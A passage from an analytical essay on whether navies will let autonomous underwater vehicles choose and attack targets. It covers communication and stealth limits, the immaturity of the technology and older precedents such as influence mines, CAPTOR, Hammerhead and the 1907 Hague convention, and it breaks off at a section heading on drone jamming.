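Surfacing can reveal a vehicle's position. Sparrow and Lucas treat this as close to decisive, arguing that an effective submersible must be able to operate autonomously because any emission risks giving away its presence and position. The Defense Science Board rejected the assumption that an uncrewed vehicle must always stay hidden. It found that the US Navy tended to design such vehicles as though they were submarines, with great stealth, endurance and autonomy, and that rising costs had helped to end several programmes. With no crew at risk and enough cheap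 vehicles in the water, the Navy could accept losing one. The vehicle could then surface to run a diesel engine and communicate with people, and it would need less autonomy because it communicated more often.

This answer suits cheap vehicles better than large ones. Australia is unlikely to treat its costly Ghost Sharks as expendable. An enemy that spots even a cheap vehicle can infer that an operation is under way.

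UNIDIR describes the difficulty as a paradox. Silence hides the vehicle and gives an enemy fewer chances to jam it or take it over, but it also deprives the owners of the status checks and updated orders they need to keep the vehicle within the law. Silence is therefore both the vehicle's most useful military property and its most worrying one, and better engineering won't change that as long as contacting its owners exposes the vehicle.

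Sparrow and Lucas consider a compromise in which the vehicle acts alone but consults a person whenever the risk of hitting an unlawful target passes a set threshold. They object that judging this risk may be no easier than identifying the target, and that contacting a person would still endanger the vehicle's stealth. But they also explain how the lack of a crew could count against delegation. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, and a vehicle with nobody aboard can take more of them because no crew is put at risk. It could use active sonar, surface, or wait for approval. A navy might reply that losing the vehicle would endanger friendly forces who rely on it, which is a strong argument in the middle of a battle but a weak one on a lone patrol.

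### Missions that cannot wait

The disadvantage of requesting permission depends on how long the target stays within reach. If a vehicle can detect a ship 5 nautical miles away, a ship that passes directly overhead at 15 knots stays within that distance for 40 minutes. That is ample time for a two-minute acoustic exchange and probably for a trip to the surface. But if the vehicle checks for orders only every twelve hours, the ship may be 180 nautical miles away before permission arrives.

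When a vehicle trails a submarine, the obstacle to asking for instructions is the need for stealth rather than delay. The target may stay within reach for days, which leaves plenty of time to ask, but the vehicle may lose track of it while coming up to communicate, and an acoustic message may alert the other crew.

The argument from speed is strongest for Strachan's combat between uncrewed vehicles. Two vehicles approaching each other at 5 knots each close a 200 m gap in under 40 seconds. A sound signal takes longer than that just to reach a command post 100 km away. Delegation is also easier to defend here, because a mistake destroys only a machine if the target really is uncrewed.

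### The "uncluttered" sea

Sparrow and Lucas give good reasons to think that targets are easier to identify at sea. There are fewer objects to confuse, and sonar and radar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and other sensors distinguish fighters from civilians on land. Identification looks easiest in submarine hunting, because hardly any commercial traffic moves underwater, and the few civilian submarines of comparable size or sound work mostly around oil rigs and seabed cables.

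UNIDIR reported the general claim but doubted it. It observed that most of outer space is empty too, but satellites crowd into a few useful orbits. Similarly, the waters that navies most want to control, such as the Red Sea and the areas around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, are often crowded or contested. The spread of uncrewed vehicles will add to the clutter. A vehicle that recognises ships by their sound needs a library of acoustic signatures, and this library goes out of date as ships wear or undergo refits and as new kinds of craft appear. A vehicle already at sea and out of contact cannot receive the new entries.

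The two positions are compatible, because much of the crowding is at the surface. A vehicle permitted to attack only deeply submerged targets would meet few civilians, even under a busy shipping lane, while one permitted to attack ships would meet all the traffic. The "uncluttered" premise therefore supports autonomous anti-submarine warfare much better than autonomous attacks on surface shipping.

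Even in empty water, the absence of civilians does not make every contact a lawful target. Sparrow and Lucas list four hard cases:

- a warship that belongs to a neutral country;
- an enemy ship that has surrendered;
- a ship too badly damaged to fight, whose crew may be unable to signal;
- a merchant ship that may or may not be carrying enemy troops.

Under water, a machine could still mistake a neutral submarine for an enemy one. The submerged target it is least likely to confuse with a civilian vessel may be a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, and a mistake involving one could be far worse than the loss of a merchant ship.

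Sparrow and Lucas also argue that a low error rate may not be enough. If shipowners know that autonomous weapons are operating in an area, they may keep their vessels in port even when the risk is small. This would harm trade even if the weapons had not hit anyone.

### From independent steering to independent attack

The premises about communication apply to every decision a vehicle makes, but they are most convincing for decisions that come up constantly and do little harm when wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned submarines seen as key to dominating the world's oceans* quotes a report that calls UUVs that can work without continuous links "essential" and gives planning a path around obstacles as an example. Duane Fotheringham of HII, an American shipbuilder that also makes UUVs, praises the ability of robotic systems to "go off" on dangerous missions and describes vehicles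 that leave a submarine and serve as its remote sensors. A navy can accept all of this and still forbid its vehicles to fire weapons.

Lucas's own example also stops short of using weapons. He imagines a UUV on a reconnaissance mission near disputed islands in the East China Sea. It finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for minerals, and the submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that a third country controls. Lucas argues that the vehicle has about as much autonomy in such a mission as a human commander would, since both have orders to search, find and report, and then to continue or return. At the edge of the sanctuary, a human commander's standing orders would be to contact headquarters for clearance or break off. Lucas would program the UUV to do the same, so the two have similar autonomy partly because the commander also needs clearance to go beyond the orders.

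Naval tradition also doesn't settle whether governments would accept an armed XLUUV that chose its own targets. Navies let captains act alone because they trust a trained officer's judgement. They let mines operate alone, although mines have no judgement, largely because a mine stays in one area. The XLUUV would be able to move as freely as a captain's vessel, but with no captain aboard.

To reach weapons, the argument needs a further premise: for some class of target, a navy would lose more by asking permission than it would lose through the mistakes that a person would have prevented, and its political leaders would accept those mistakes. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a contact is not a lawful target, *s* the share of such errors that a person would catch, and *L* the harm that one mistaken attack does. Asking has a chance *q* of losing a genuine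 target worth *V*, and a chance *r* of losing the vehicle, worth *C*. Delegation pays when

(1 − *p*)*qV* + *rC* > *psL*.

As an example with invented values, suppose the target is worth 100 and the vehicle 20. Asking a person for permission to attack loses the target 30 per cent of the time and the vehicle 5 per cent, but the person would catch half the errors. If 1 contact in 100 would be unlawful to attack, delegation is the better choice unless a mistaken attack does more than about 61 times as much harm as a successful one does good. If the proportion is 1 in 5, as it might be in a crowded strait, that threshold falls to 2.5 times.

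Stealth and urgency raise *q* and *r*, and an empty sea lowers *p*. A slow link lowers *s*, because a person looking at a tiny sonar image will catch few errors, and this also favours delegation. None of the five premises determines how large *L* is. For a steering decision, it is usually no more than the loss of the vehicle. For an attack, it could be the loss of a ferry full of passengers or the start of a war, and the value a government puts on avoiding those outcomes is a political judgement.

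According to an analysis of US–China relations from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because people cannot easily see how advanced AI models reach their decisions. The analysis predicts that senior policymakers will confine autonomous systems to missions such as gathering intelligence and deploying advanced smart mines. Because a mine attacks without further approval, this forecast still allows for delegation under water, though probably to a stationary weapon rather than a vehicle that searches for targets.

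## The view that undersea autonomy is immature and weapon decisions will stay with people

The Belfer Center's forecast concerns what political leaders will permit. Most sceptics also doubt what the vehicles can do. Furgolle, who makes the fullest case on capability, judged in January 2026 that the technology for fully autonomous operations was still embryonic. He says much less about who should decide to fire. On that question, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), writing mainly about surface craft, said that no naval drone was yet truly autonomous and predicted that few ever would be, because of legal, ethical and escalation concerns.

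### Why Furgolle calls the technology embryonic

Furgolle divides an underwater drone into building blocks: navigation, energy, detection, communication and mission autonomy. Engineers have advanced some of these faster than others, and a fully autonomous vehicle needs them all. He also sets a high standard for absolute autonomy, which would require a drone to carry out complex missions as well as a human crew, within a force of cooperating machines.

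Navigation is difficult because satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. It has to work out its position from its own movements, and small errors add up. An unmeasured current of half a knot will carry it 12 nautical miles off course in a day. According to Furgolle, better inertial sensors, sonar that measures speed, and acoustic beacons at known positions have removed some of the obstacles. He still considers navigation a crucial problem for any vehicle that leaves a programmed or regular route, and expects full autonomy to require several methods at once.

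One such method matches the shape of the seabed to a stored map, so it works only where the navy has a map. Survey ships collect depths, currents and temperature profiles slowly, and governments treat the results as sensitive military data. A vehicle may therefore navigate well in home waters but poorly off a foreign coast, unless an ally shares its surveys. Autonomy may mature first in home waters, where it is least needed because a navy can most easily install communication relays there.

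Energy limits a vehicle's decision-making as well as its range, because its computers and power-intensive active sonar draw on the same batteries as the propeller. Furgolle considers lithium-ion batteries not quite reliable enough for military use. The US Navy began a hydrogen fuel-cell project in 2023. Other researchers are working on underwater charging stations, but somebody would have to install and maintain them, and the vehicles would have to dock without help.

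Reliability matters more as missions get longer, because nobody is aboard to make repairs. Suppose faults serious enough to end a mission occur on average once every 1,000 hours. A vehicle then has about an 83 per cent chance of completing an eight-day voyage but only a 26 per cent chance of completing one of eight weeks. The 1,000-hour figure is invented, but the chance of completion would fall steeply with voyage length at any constant failure rate.

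Experience with surface vessels suggests that the problem is real. According to a June 2023 audit that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US Navy's large surface prototypes had covered more than 100,000 nautical miles under autonomous control but still needed constant monitoring offshore and people aboard near the coast. Congress had already told the Navy not to start full programmes until it was clear that the machinery could run for weeks or months without sailors to maintain it.

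Corrosion and pressure make upkeep harder under water. Furgolle finds that most new manufacturers have concentrated on production, and that no network of spare parts and travelling technicians exists to support vehicles far from home. Defense One (2025) quotes Fralick, an engineer or official, as saying that the Navy was only starting to work out how to recharge uncrewed craft in general and provide their communications.

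A navy could avoid repairs by treating the vehicles as disposable, but that depends on their price. Furgolle puts the price of a commercial underwater glider at a few thousand euros and that of a military one at about €250,000. Some owners will also want to add devices that help them recover a lost vehicle or destroy it before an enemy can study it, and these raise the cost. China seized an American UUV in 2016 and returned it a few days later. Furgolle thinks China probably had it long enough to help its own programme.

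Uncrewed vehicles still need mission planners, maintenance staff and analysts, and navies already struggle to recruit and keep people with these skills. For the first phase of Project Cabot, Britain's plan for a network of submarine-hunting drones in the North Atlantic, the Royal Navy intends to pay a contractor to run the vehicles under state supervision while its own staff interpret the data.

Most of these weaknesses affect whether a vehicle can reach its patrol area and keep working there. They matter less to whether it could choose a target. The main technical difficulty in choosing one is object recognition, which Furgolle says is less advanced underwater than in the air or on land. He also accepts that specialised systems, built for one clearly defined task, are getting better at tactical decisions. Attacking anything that fits a fixed description inside a marked area is such a task,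 so a navy could let a vehicle do it long before it had one that met his standard of full autonomy.

An older American study, Calfee's *Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority* (2021), helps explain why the decision-making software fell behind. It drew on interviews with more than 145 specialists at over 50 organisations. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations were working on navigation control, often without coordinating, while mission autonomy and testing received the fewest resources. One team built a working prototype of mission software, but the Navy abandoned it when the research money ran out. Calfee also cites an estimate that testing critical conventional software costs seven times as much as developing it, and expected the ratio to be at least as high for autonomous software.

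Calfee's interviews ended in January 2019, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the shortage of capable software is probably less severe now. The testing problem may have eased less. He was concerned that a system that learns from data may do something on a mission that its testers never saw, and a more capable system can still do that.

### Orca's cost and schedule

Sceptics can point to Orca, the US Navy's minelaying XLUUV, as evidence that large vehicles arrive slowly. The Navy began the project in 2017 to meet an urgent need, which under Pentagon policy generally calls for delivery within two years. Boeing planned to deliver the first vehicle in December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. As of June 2023, it expected to deliver them between March and August 2024.

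The cost had also risen by $242 million, or 64 per cent, over the 2016 estimate, according to government auditors quoted in the Congressional Research Service's report of 20 December 2023. Those figures imply a rise from about $380 million to about $620 million. Part of the increase was the $73 million the Navy paid for the sixth, unplanned test vehicle, which had neither the planned battery nor the payload section.

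The auditors put some of the blame on the pandemic and some on design changes. Boeing had to replace the planned battery to meet the Navy's endurance requirement, and in March 2023 the new one was still unfinished. The Navy classed the vehicles as prototypes, so it had also not required Boeing to show that it was ready to build them. The programme office replied that it was developing the first autonomous diesel-electric submarine faster than a traditional programme would. When underwater tests of the first vehicle began in March 2023, the programme manager described the initial results as good.

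This record is good evidence that large vehicles are hard to build on time. It is much weaker evidence about delegation, because the published explanations concern batteries, suppliers and management, not the software that would make decisions at sea. The delays don't show whether an Orca with a working battery would be ready for more or less authority than the Navy wants to give it.

Like Orca, other American UUV programmes ran into trouble. In July 2023 a Senate committee noted that the Navy had cut short Barracuda, paused Knifefish before production and cancelled Snakehead. The committee contrasted them with Anguilla, a large UUV that was on time and on budget and had become ready for missions four years after its initial design review. It credited a different development approach, based on open, modular software. One success doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that some of the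 delay came from how the Navy ran its programmes, which it can change, rather than from the inherent difficulty of working under water.

### Independent missions without independent attacks

Even a vehicle that worked well would not necessarily receive permission to fire. In an article from 2022 or later, Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submarine officers writing in a personal capacity, proposed a way to separate a vehicle's performance from its permission to fire. They modelled how many people the SSN(X), the Navy's planned next attack submarine, would need to operate a group of UUVs. Space is the main constraint, since each additional person aboard needs a bunk, food and oxygen.

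In the model, the operators have one of three roles, depending on the mission. The last two columns show the model's results for a submarine with eight UUVs.

| Human role | Vehicles per UUV crew | Missions | UUV crews aboard | Miles scanned per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: continuous control or supervision | 1 | Using weapons | 4 | 240 |
| On the loop: the vehicle asks for direction when it needs it | up to 3 | Coordinated search, tracking an enemy | 4 | 659 |
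| Out of the loop: no input needed, though the vehicle still accepts commands | up to 18 | Activities without weapons, such as seabed surveys | 2 | 659 |

Half the crews are on duty at any time, so four crews that each control one vehicle can keep two vehicles working, whether the submarine carries three or eight. If each crew supervises three vehicles, the fleet of eight provides 2.75 times as much coverage. Making the vehicles fully independent adds no further coverage, presumably because recharging and other constraints already limit them, but it halves the number of crews.

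Under this scheme, a UUV could spend days surveying the seabed or listening near a cable without instructions. If it found a submarine, it would follow the contact and ask an operator for direction when necessary. A person would take continuous control before any attack. The vehicle would have less freedom as the potential harm increased, and a long mission alone would not give it authority over weapons.

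Calfee similarly wanted people to keep a few important decisions, such as changing the mission's priorities and selecting and engaging targets. One operator would supervise several vehicles, which would do most of their work independently and report back.

The staffing model assumes that people will control weapons. Landreth and Pfau did not test whether machines would choose targets badly, and US weapons policy does not require the continuous control they assume. They took the ratio of one crew to one vehicle from armed aerial drones, each of which occupies a pilot continuously, and they call the ratio of three a first approximation. The model therefore shows how much crew human control would require and how much coverage would be lost, but not that the Navy will accept those consequences.

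The scheme also depends on distance. Landreth and Pfau expect operators to control UUVs that are fairly close to the submarine and to receive only occasional status updates from those farther away. This could work for a vehicle that a submarine launches and recovers. Nobody could continuously control an XLUUV hundreds of miles from the nearest crewed submarine, so its owners would have to keep it unarmed or relax the rule.

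Even close to the submarine, the rule would limit how many armed vehicles a captain could use in battle. With four UUV crews aboard, a captain with eight armed vehicles could use only two at a time. The shortage of bunks, which makes independent surveys attractive, would also give the captain a reason to want independent attacks.

Legal uncertainty gives governments a reason to keep weapon decisions with people. 360info notes that there is no agreement on whether an uncrewed vessel is legally a ship, let alone a warship, and that an adversary might board or seize one that lacked a warship's immunity. It also calls torpedo attacks without a person in the loop "a confronting ethical and legal dilemma". A government under pressure could still decide to let the vehicle fire without human approval.

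### Why the pressure to delegate remains

Immature technology can delay delegation without making it less desirable. The National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) listed greater autonomy as a way round poor undersea communications, and that reasoning still applies. The sceptics also have a point, however, because navies have wanted more autonomous vehicles for two decades and still have largely pre-programmed ones.

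The naval commentator Tom Sharpe, in *Some caution over uncrewed vessels*, thinks the direction towards autonomy is "unambiguous" and that countries differ only in how fast they move. He attributes the trend to the need for "lethal mass", or large numbers of weapons. His example is Herne, an XLUUV that BAE and Cellula Robotics plan to offer for sale from the end of 2026. If navies can buy such vehicles ready-made, Orca's long development may be a poor guide to how soon others will have them.

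Some navies also have few alternatives. Furgolle says Britain adopted its approach out of necessity, because the Royal Navy is short of conventional ships while Russian submarine activity in the North Atlantic is increasing. Britain's Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 commits the country to a fleet of frigates operating alongside uncrewed vessels above and below the surface. In *Uncrewed and untested*, Parker criticises the plan, describing it as a blueprint for fewer crewed surface warships and greater reliance on large uncrewed vessels. Germany, which has trouble finding enough sailors, wants six large underwater reconnaissance drones by 2035 alongside six to nine crewed submarines.

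The British and German plans mostly use machines for searching, which fits the sceptics' view that people will keep making the weapon decisions. Iran and Indonesia may be a better test of that view. Furgolle says they want uncrewed vehicles as a cheaper, mainly defensive substitute for submarines, and such a substitute has to be able to sink ships. A navy could still require human approval before the vehicle attacks, but one with few crewed submarines has fewer other ways to attack if it loses contact with the vehicle.

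War could also lower the reliability that a navy demands, as it did for Ukraine's naval drones. The vehicle discussed earlier has a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-week mission. If a navy sends four, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one completes the mission is 70 per cent. That may be good enough for a navy with cheap vehicles and no submarine to spare. The choice would be much harder with Orcas, since the US Navy, in its 2023 budget plans, priced the next one at $113 million.

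Sending extra vehicles can make up for breakdowns, but it makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each of the four had a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong ship, sending all of them would raise the chance of at least one such attack to nearly 4 per cent. A mistaken attack may also harm strangers, whereas a breakdown mostly harms the navy itself. Wartime need is therefore a stronger argument for sending out unreliable vehicles than for letting them choose what to sink. A government fighting for survival might still do both, especially in waters that it believed civilian ships had left.

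### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The best evidence against the claim that undersea autonomy is immature would be a navy's XLUUVs repeatedly completing missions of several weeks without contact, in waters the navy had not surveyed in detail, and changing their plans sensibly when something unexpected happened. A success rate over many missions would be more convincing than one record-breaking voyage. If all the missions were surveillance, even an excellent record would not refute the prediction that weapon decisions will stay with people.

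That prediction would be wrong if a navy sent out an armed vehicle with standing permission to select a ship or submarine and attack it without further approval. A published order or a well-documented wartime attack would be sufficient evidence. Excalibur's torpedo launch doesn't show that a navy has done this, because a person may have given the command.

A navy might well keep secret what such a vehicle is permitted to do, so the lack of a confirmed case supports the sceptics only modestly. Some of their forecasts are also easier to test than others. The claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that few naval drones will ever be truly autonomous has no deadline. In 2022, Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, said the changes needed for the Navy's most ambitious mixed fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels would take at least twenty years. If that fleet is operating long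 before 2042, he will have been too cautious about the technology, but its crews may still be making every decision to fire.

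## The view that mines and torpedoes crossed this line long ago

Another view is that navies have let weapons attack without further human approval for more than a century. UNIDIR points out that arming increasingly autonomous technologies at sea is not new, citing contact mines and moored torpedoes. If these are fair precedents, an armed uncrewed submarine would continue an old practice, and the dispute is over how far to extend it.

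### Four weapons and what each one decides

A moored contact mine floats just below the surface on a cable and explodes when a hull strikes it. Many older mines had soft lead horns, each with a glass tube of acid inside. When a ship bends a horn, the glass breaks and the acid activates a battery that fires the charge. People decide where to lay the mine and how deep it floats. The mine makes no choice, and will sink a warship, a ferry or one of its owner's ships. Because it uses no power until a ship strikes it, it can stay dangerous for decades.

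An influence mine detects a ship without touching it, by sensing the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull, the noise of its machinery, or the change in water pressure as it moves. Designers can use such signals to make a mine respond only to certain types of ship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*. People choose the mine's position and settings, and it fires when the signals it senses match those settings. It stays active until its battery fails or a timer shuts it down, which may take months or longer. Iran has 5,000 to 6,000 mines of various kinds, according to a US congressional estimate quoted by Ronald (2026) in *Iran is escalating the war by mining a key oil route*.

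The Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was the US Navy's main anti-submarine mine in the Cold War. Military Periscope now lists it as historical. Aircraft or submarines laid CAPTORs in lines across deep water. Each mine's anchor sank to the bottom, and a container holding a torpedo floated upright at a preset depth. The mine's passive sonar, which listened without emitting sound, compared passing noises with a library of acoustic signatures. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, it could distinguish submarines from ships and attacked only submerged targets.

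StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2015) describes how CAPTOR detected a submarine several kilometres away, plotted its course and released a Mk 46 torpedo with an effective range of 7 km. At 40 knots, the torpedo would cover that distance in under six minutes. People chose the location and the signatures, but the mine itself selected which submarine to attack and when. It could do so for as long as its battery lasted, and nobody could update the signatures once it was laid. Although its container couldn't steer, CAPTOR was on the top rung of the ladder of authority described earlier.

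A homing torpedo is active for much less time. The American Mark 32, designed in 1942, sent out sound and steered towards the echo. NavWeaps lists its range as 9,600 yards at 12 knots, or about 24 minutes of running. People decided that there was a submarine to attack and roughly where it was, while the torpedo's guidance system determined how to reach it and, if it detected several objects, which one to follow.

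A crew that fires a homing torpedo normally has a particular target in mind, whereas a CAPTOR might fire when the crew that laid it was back in port, with no particular submarine in mind. CAPTOR is therefore a much closer precedent for an armed vehicle that attacks while out of contact.

### Torpedoes on a wire

Some torpedoes and mines stay connected to a human operator. The Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo trails a wire back to the submarine that launched it. According to Fox News' *'Quiet Death'*, the crew can use the wire to update the target information and change the torpedo's course. If the wire breaks, the torpedo homes by itself. An American submarine sank the Iranian warship IRIS Dena with a single Mk 48 in March 2026, killing 87 people. The Indian Express' *How Iran’s use of naval mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes controlled mines that people can detonate from a shore station.

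A guidance wire avoids the limits on radio and sound because the signal does not have to travel through the water. But it works only as far as it can stretch, so an operator cannot use one to supervise an XLUUV on a voyage of 1,000 nautical miles. The use of wires is also not good evidence that navies value human judgement for its own sake, since better aim is reason enough to fit a wire. A wire does, however, let an operator steer a torpedo away from the wrong target.

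That benefit depends on a person being at the other end of the wire. If an uncrewed vehicle such as Excalibur fired a Mk 48 in war while out of contact, the wire would connect the torpedo only to the vehicle's computer, and no person could control it as the crew of a submarine can.

### Hammerhead and the dormant pods

The US Navy is now buying Hammerhead, a mine that succeeds CAPTOR and carries a modified Mk 54 torpedo. Its acoustic sensor detects and classifies submarines before the mine fires, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026).

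The Hammerhead programme has moved beyond prototypes. In April 2020, NAVSEA (2020), the Navy's shipbuilding and weapons command, expected to order up to 30 prototypes and receive them by the end of fiscal year 2023. Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026) reported a new $230 million order in September 2026, running to late 2028. The order covers 188 mines, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. That is about $1.2 million each, including support equipment, which is less than a third of the $4.2 million Fox News gives for one Mk 48. The Navy has not publicly reported laying a Hammerhead in an actual operation.

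Hammerhead may give people more control than CAPTOR did. The Taiwanese journalist 吳, in *水下也要不對稱 美海軍將加速「錘頭鯊」反潛水雷生產*, writes that it has a communications module that lets a submarine control it after it is laid. If this works, the Navy could switch off a line of mines when a ceasefire begins. The submarine would probably have to come fairly close, and the mine would still choose its own targets whenever nobody was connected.

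DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned seabed pods under its Upward Falling Payloads programme that would lie dormant on the deep-ocean floor for years until someone called them to the surface. DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads Advances Deep-Sea Payload Technology* (2014) describes the systems inside as "nonlethal", though *U.S. to Test Seabed Resupply Systems by 2016* (2014) lists weaponry among the possible contents. SIGNAL's *Falling Up* (2016) reports that operators could wake a pod from hundreds of miles away. It is unclear whether the Navy ever adopted the pods, as public accounts of the programme are now about ten years old.

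Even an armed pod would be a poor precedent for machine authority, because it would stay dormant until a person signaled it. It suggests an alternative in which a weapon could lie hidden for years and people would still make the decision, provided that a short signal could reach it.

### What the 1907 convention restricts

Governments began to regulate unattended weapons early. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had gone on sinking neutral ships after the fighting ended. Delegates at The Hague signed Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines, on 18 October 1907, and it entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its first article, in the text published by the State Department, forbids:

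- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that stay live after missing.

The convention sets no fixed time limit for anchored mines. The parties promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer being watched, the parties must tell shipowners where the danger is, but only as soon as military needs permit. The convention also forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but a government can avoid this ban by claiming a second purpose. The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it.

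Haines (2014) concludes in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it helped to shape customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states without a treaty. Its rules on mines cover only contact mines, not modern influence mines. CAPTOR and Hammerhead are not contact mines, so at most the convention's rule on torpedoes that miss would cover them.

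The text does not require a person to approve an attack. The delegates restricted where a weapon could end up and how long it could stay dangerous, and accepted that it would go off by itself. This supports the view that governments settled the matter long ago. But the delegates wrote in the preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" contact mines as things stood, which sounds more like resignation than approval. Governments that tolerated a weapon many navies already relied on might still object to a new one.

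The one-hour rule is also relevant to roaming vehicles. It was meant to stop weapons from moving about after their owners had lost control of them, and an XLUUV out of contact may do that for weeks. The comparison is inexact because a drifting mine goes wherever the current takes it, while a working vehicle can stay inside a marked area. UNIDIR therefore wants more thought about how drifting differs from navigating. It also suspects that CAPTOR's limited mobility may be one reason the weapon raised so little concern about human control.

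### What changes when the weapon can move

A moored weapon with a reach of 7 km threatens a circle of about 154 km². A vehicle with the same reach that travels in a straight line at 5 knots for eight days threatens about 25,000 km² in total, about 160 times as much. It won't necessarily meet 160 times as many ships, because a mine can be laid in a busy lane where ships come to it. But whoever authorises the vehicle must be confident that anything in that larger area that matches its target description may lawfully be attacked.

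The people who lay a mine have to judge a small area correctly for months ahead, while those who fire a homing torpedo have to judge a few kilometres of water correctly for a few minutes. The people who send an armed XLUUV on a long patrol would have to judge a large area over a long time, which none of the older weapons requires.

Movement also makes the weapon harder to avoid. A merchant captain who has been warned of a minefield can go round it, but a vehicle that chooses its own route may be anywhere in its patrol area and can follow a ship that tries to leave.

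Real minefields are less orderly than this comparison assumes. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran's Hormuz trap*, reported that analysts in March 2026 thought Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz were in fixed positions that Iran knew. ABP Live's *Iran ‘Loses Track’ Of Mines Planted Under Hormuz, Reopening Delayed* later reported US officials' claims that Iran may not have recorded all the positions accurately and that some mines could drift. The United States was at war with Iran, so its officials' account needs some caution. A mine's trigger may not be narrow either, since a contact mine responds to any hull. A vehicle that attacked only submerged targets inside a small area could well endanger fewer bystanders than a carelessly laid minefield.

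The types of weapon also overlap. Defense Daily's *Navy To Increase Hammerhead Mine Orders* shows American sailors at Guam in 2022 loading a Mk 67, a mine that travels to its position under its own power and then waits. Anduril offers its Copperhead as an underwater vehicle for rapid-response missions and, in the Copperhead-M version, as a torpedo (Albon, 2025, *Anduril unveils ‘Copperhead’ line of autonomous underwater vehicles*). A torpedo with several weeks' endurance and permission to search would be an armed roaming vehicle. A navy could end up with one through a series of improvements, none of which looked like a new kind of delegation.

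UNIDIR notes that the precedents on mines help only if an armed uncrewed vehicle legally counts as a weapon. If it counts as a vessel, it has duties that don't apply to mines, such as helping shipwrecked sailors.

### An XLUUV that lays the mines

The hardest case for the analogy is an uncrewed submarine that lays weapons like Hammerhead. The US Navy plans to use Orca for this, and Military Periscope describes the laying as covert. There is no public report that Orca has laid one, but related events have come closer. In August, *Hadalus UUV launches MCM effects in US Navy exercise* (Hill, 2026) reported that another XLUUV had released payloads for countering mines. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that on 29 November a US aircraft destroyed an Iranian uncrewed surface vessel that US Central Command said was trying to lay mines in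 the strait. US forces had seen the launch, but they might not have noticed a submerged vehicle. It is unclear whether someone was steering the surface vessel by radio.

The table shows who makes each decision in three versions of such a mission, assuming nobody can contact the vehicle after it leaves.

| Decision | Crewed minelayer | XLUUV with fixed positions | XLUUV that chooses positions |
|---|---|---|---|
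| Whether to mine the area | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Where each mine goes | Planners and crew | Planners, before departure | Vehicle, within set limits |
| Whether to hold back on arrival | Crew | Nobody, unless the software checks | Vehicle |
| What the mine may attack | People who set the mine | People who set the mine | People who set the mine |
| When to fire, and at which vessel | Mine | Mine | Mine |

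The mine makes the final choice in all three versions, so removing the crew does not delegate the decision to fire any further. It does remove a person's last chance to see the place before it becomes dangerous. A captain who finds a fishing fleet there can leave without laying any mines, while an uncrewed vehicle on a plotted route may lay them anyway.

A vehicle that chooses where to lay mines has much more authority, because a minefield's purpose depends on where the mines are. The US Navy's top officer said Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz to push merchant ships towards its own shore, where it could control them and collect tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). Software that moved such a minefield a few kilometres could close a route that its government had meant to leave open.

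The vehicle might also lay mines in response to what it hears. If it detected a submarine heading for a strait, it could place a Hammerhead in the submarine's path and leave. The mine would then wait in one place for a matching sound, as CAPTOR did. But the vehicle would in effect have selected that submarine and arranged an attack on it, even though it never fired a weapon. Describing the vehicle only as transport, as Naval News does with China's AJX002, would leave out that decision.

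A navy that wanted people to keep this authority could fix every mine's position before the vehicle departs. It could also have the vehicle lay the mines switched off and let a person activate them later with a short acoustic signal. Remote activation would require something like Hammerhead's reported communications module, and a submarine or relay close enough to send the signal.

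## The view that jamming will bring lethal autonomy sooner than seawater

On this view, machines will receive lethal authority in the air before they receive it under water, because electronic warfare is already pushing armies to hand over such decisions. Russia and Ukraine lose drones to jamming every day, and both now use software that finishes an attack after the radio link is lost. Ukraine's naval drones depend on similar links at the surface of the Black Sea. By contrast, only a few navies own underwater vehicles that could lay mines or launch torpedoes while out of contact.

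*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, makes the general argument that military planners expect an enemy to jam the links to remotely operated weapons, so developers build weapons that can keep fighting when cut off. The survey also cites a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, years before Excalibur launched a torpedo.

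The savings help explain the speed of the change. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most drone units were hitting only 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, mainly because of jamming, according to The Christian Science Monitor. At that rate a unit uses two or three drones for each hit. The official predicted about 80 per cent with AI, or five drones for every four hits. The drones are also cheap enough to experiment with, whereas an Orca is not. Ukraine allocated around €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or about €3,300 each, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

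### What the operators had already chosen

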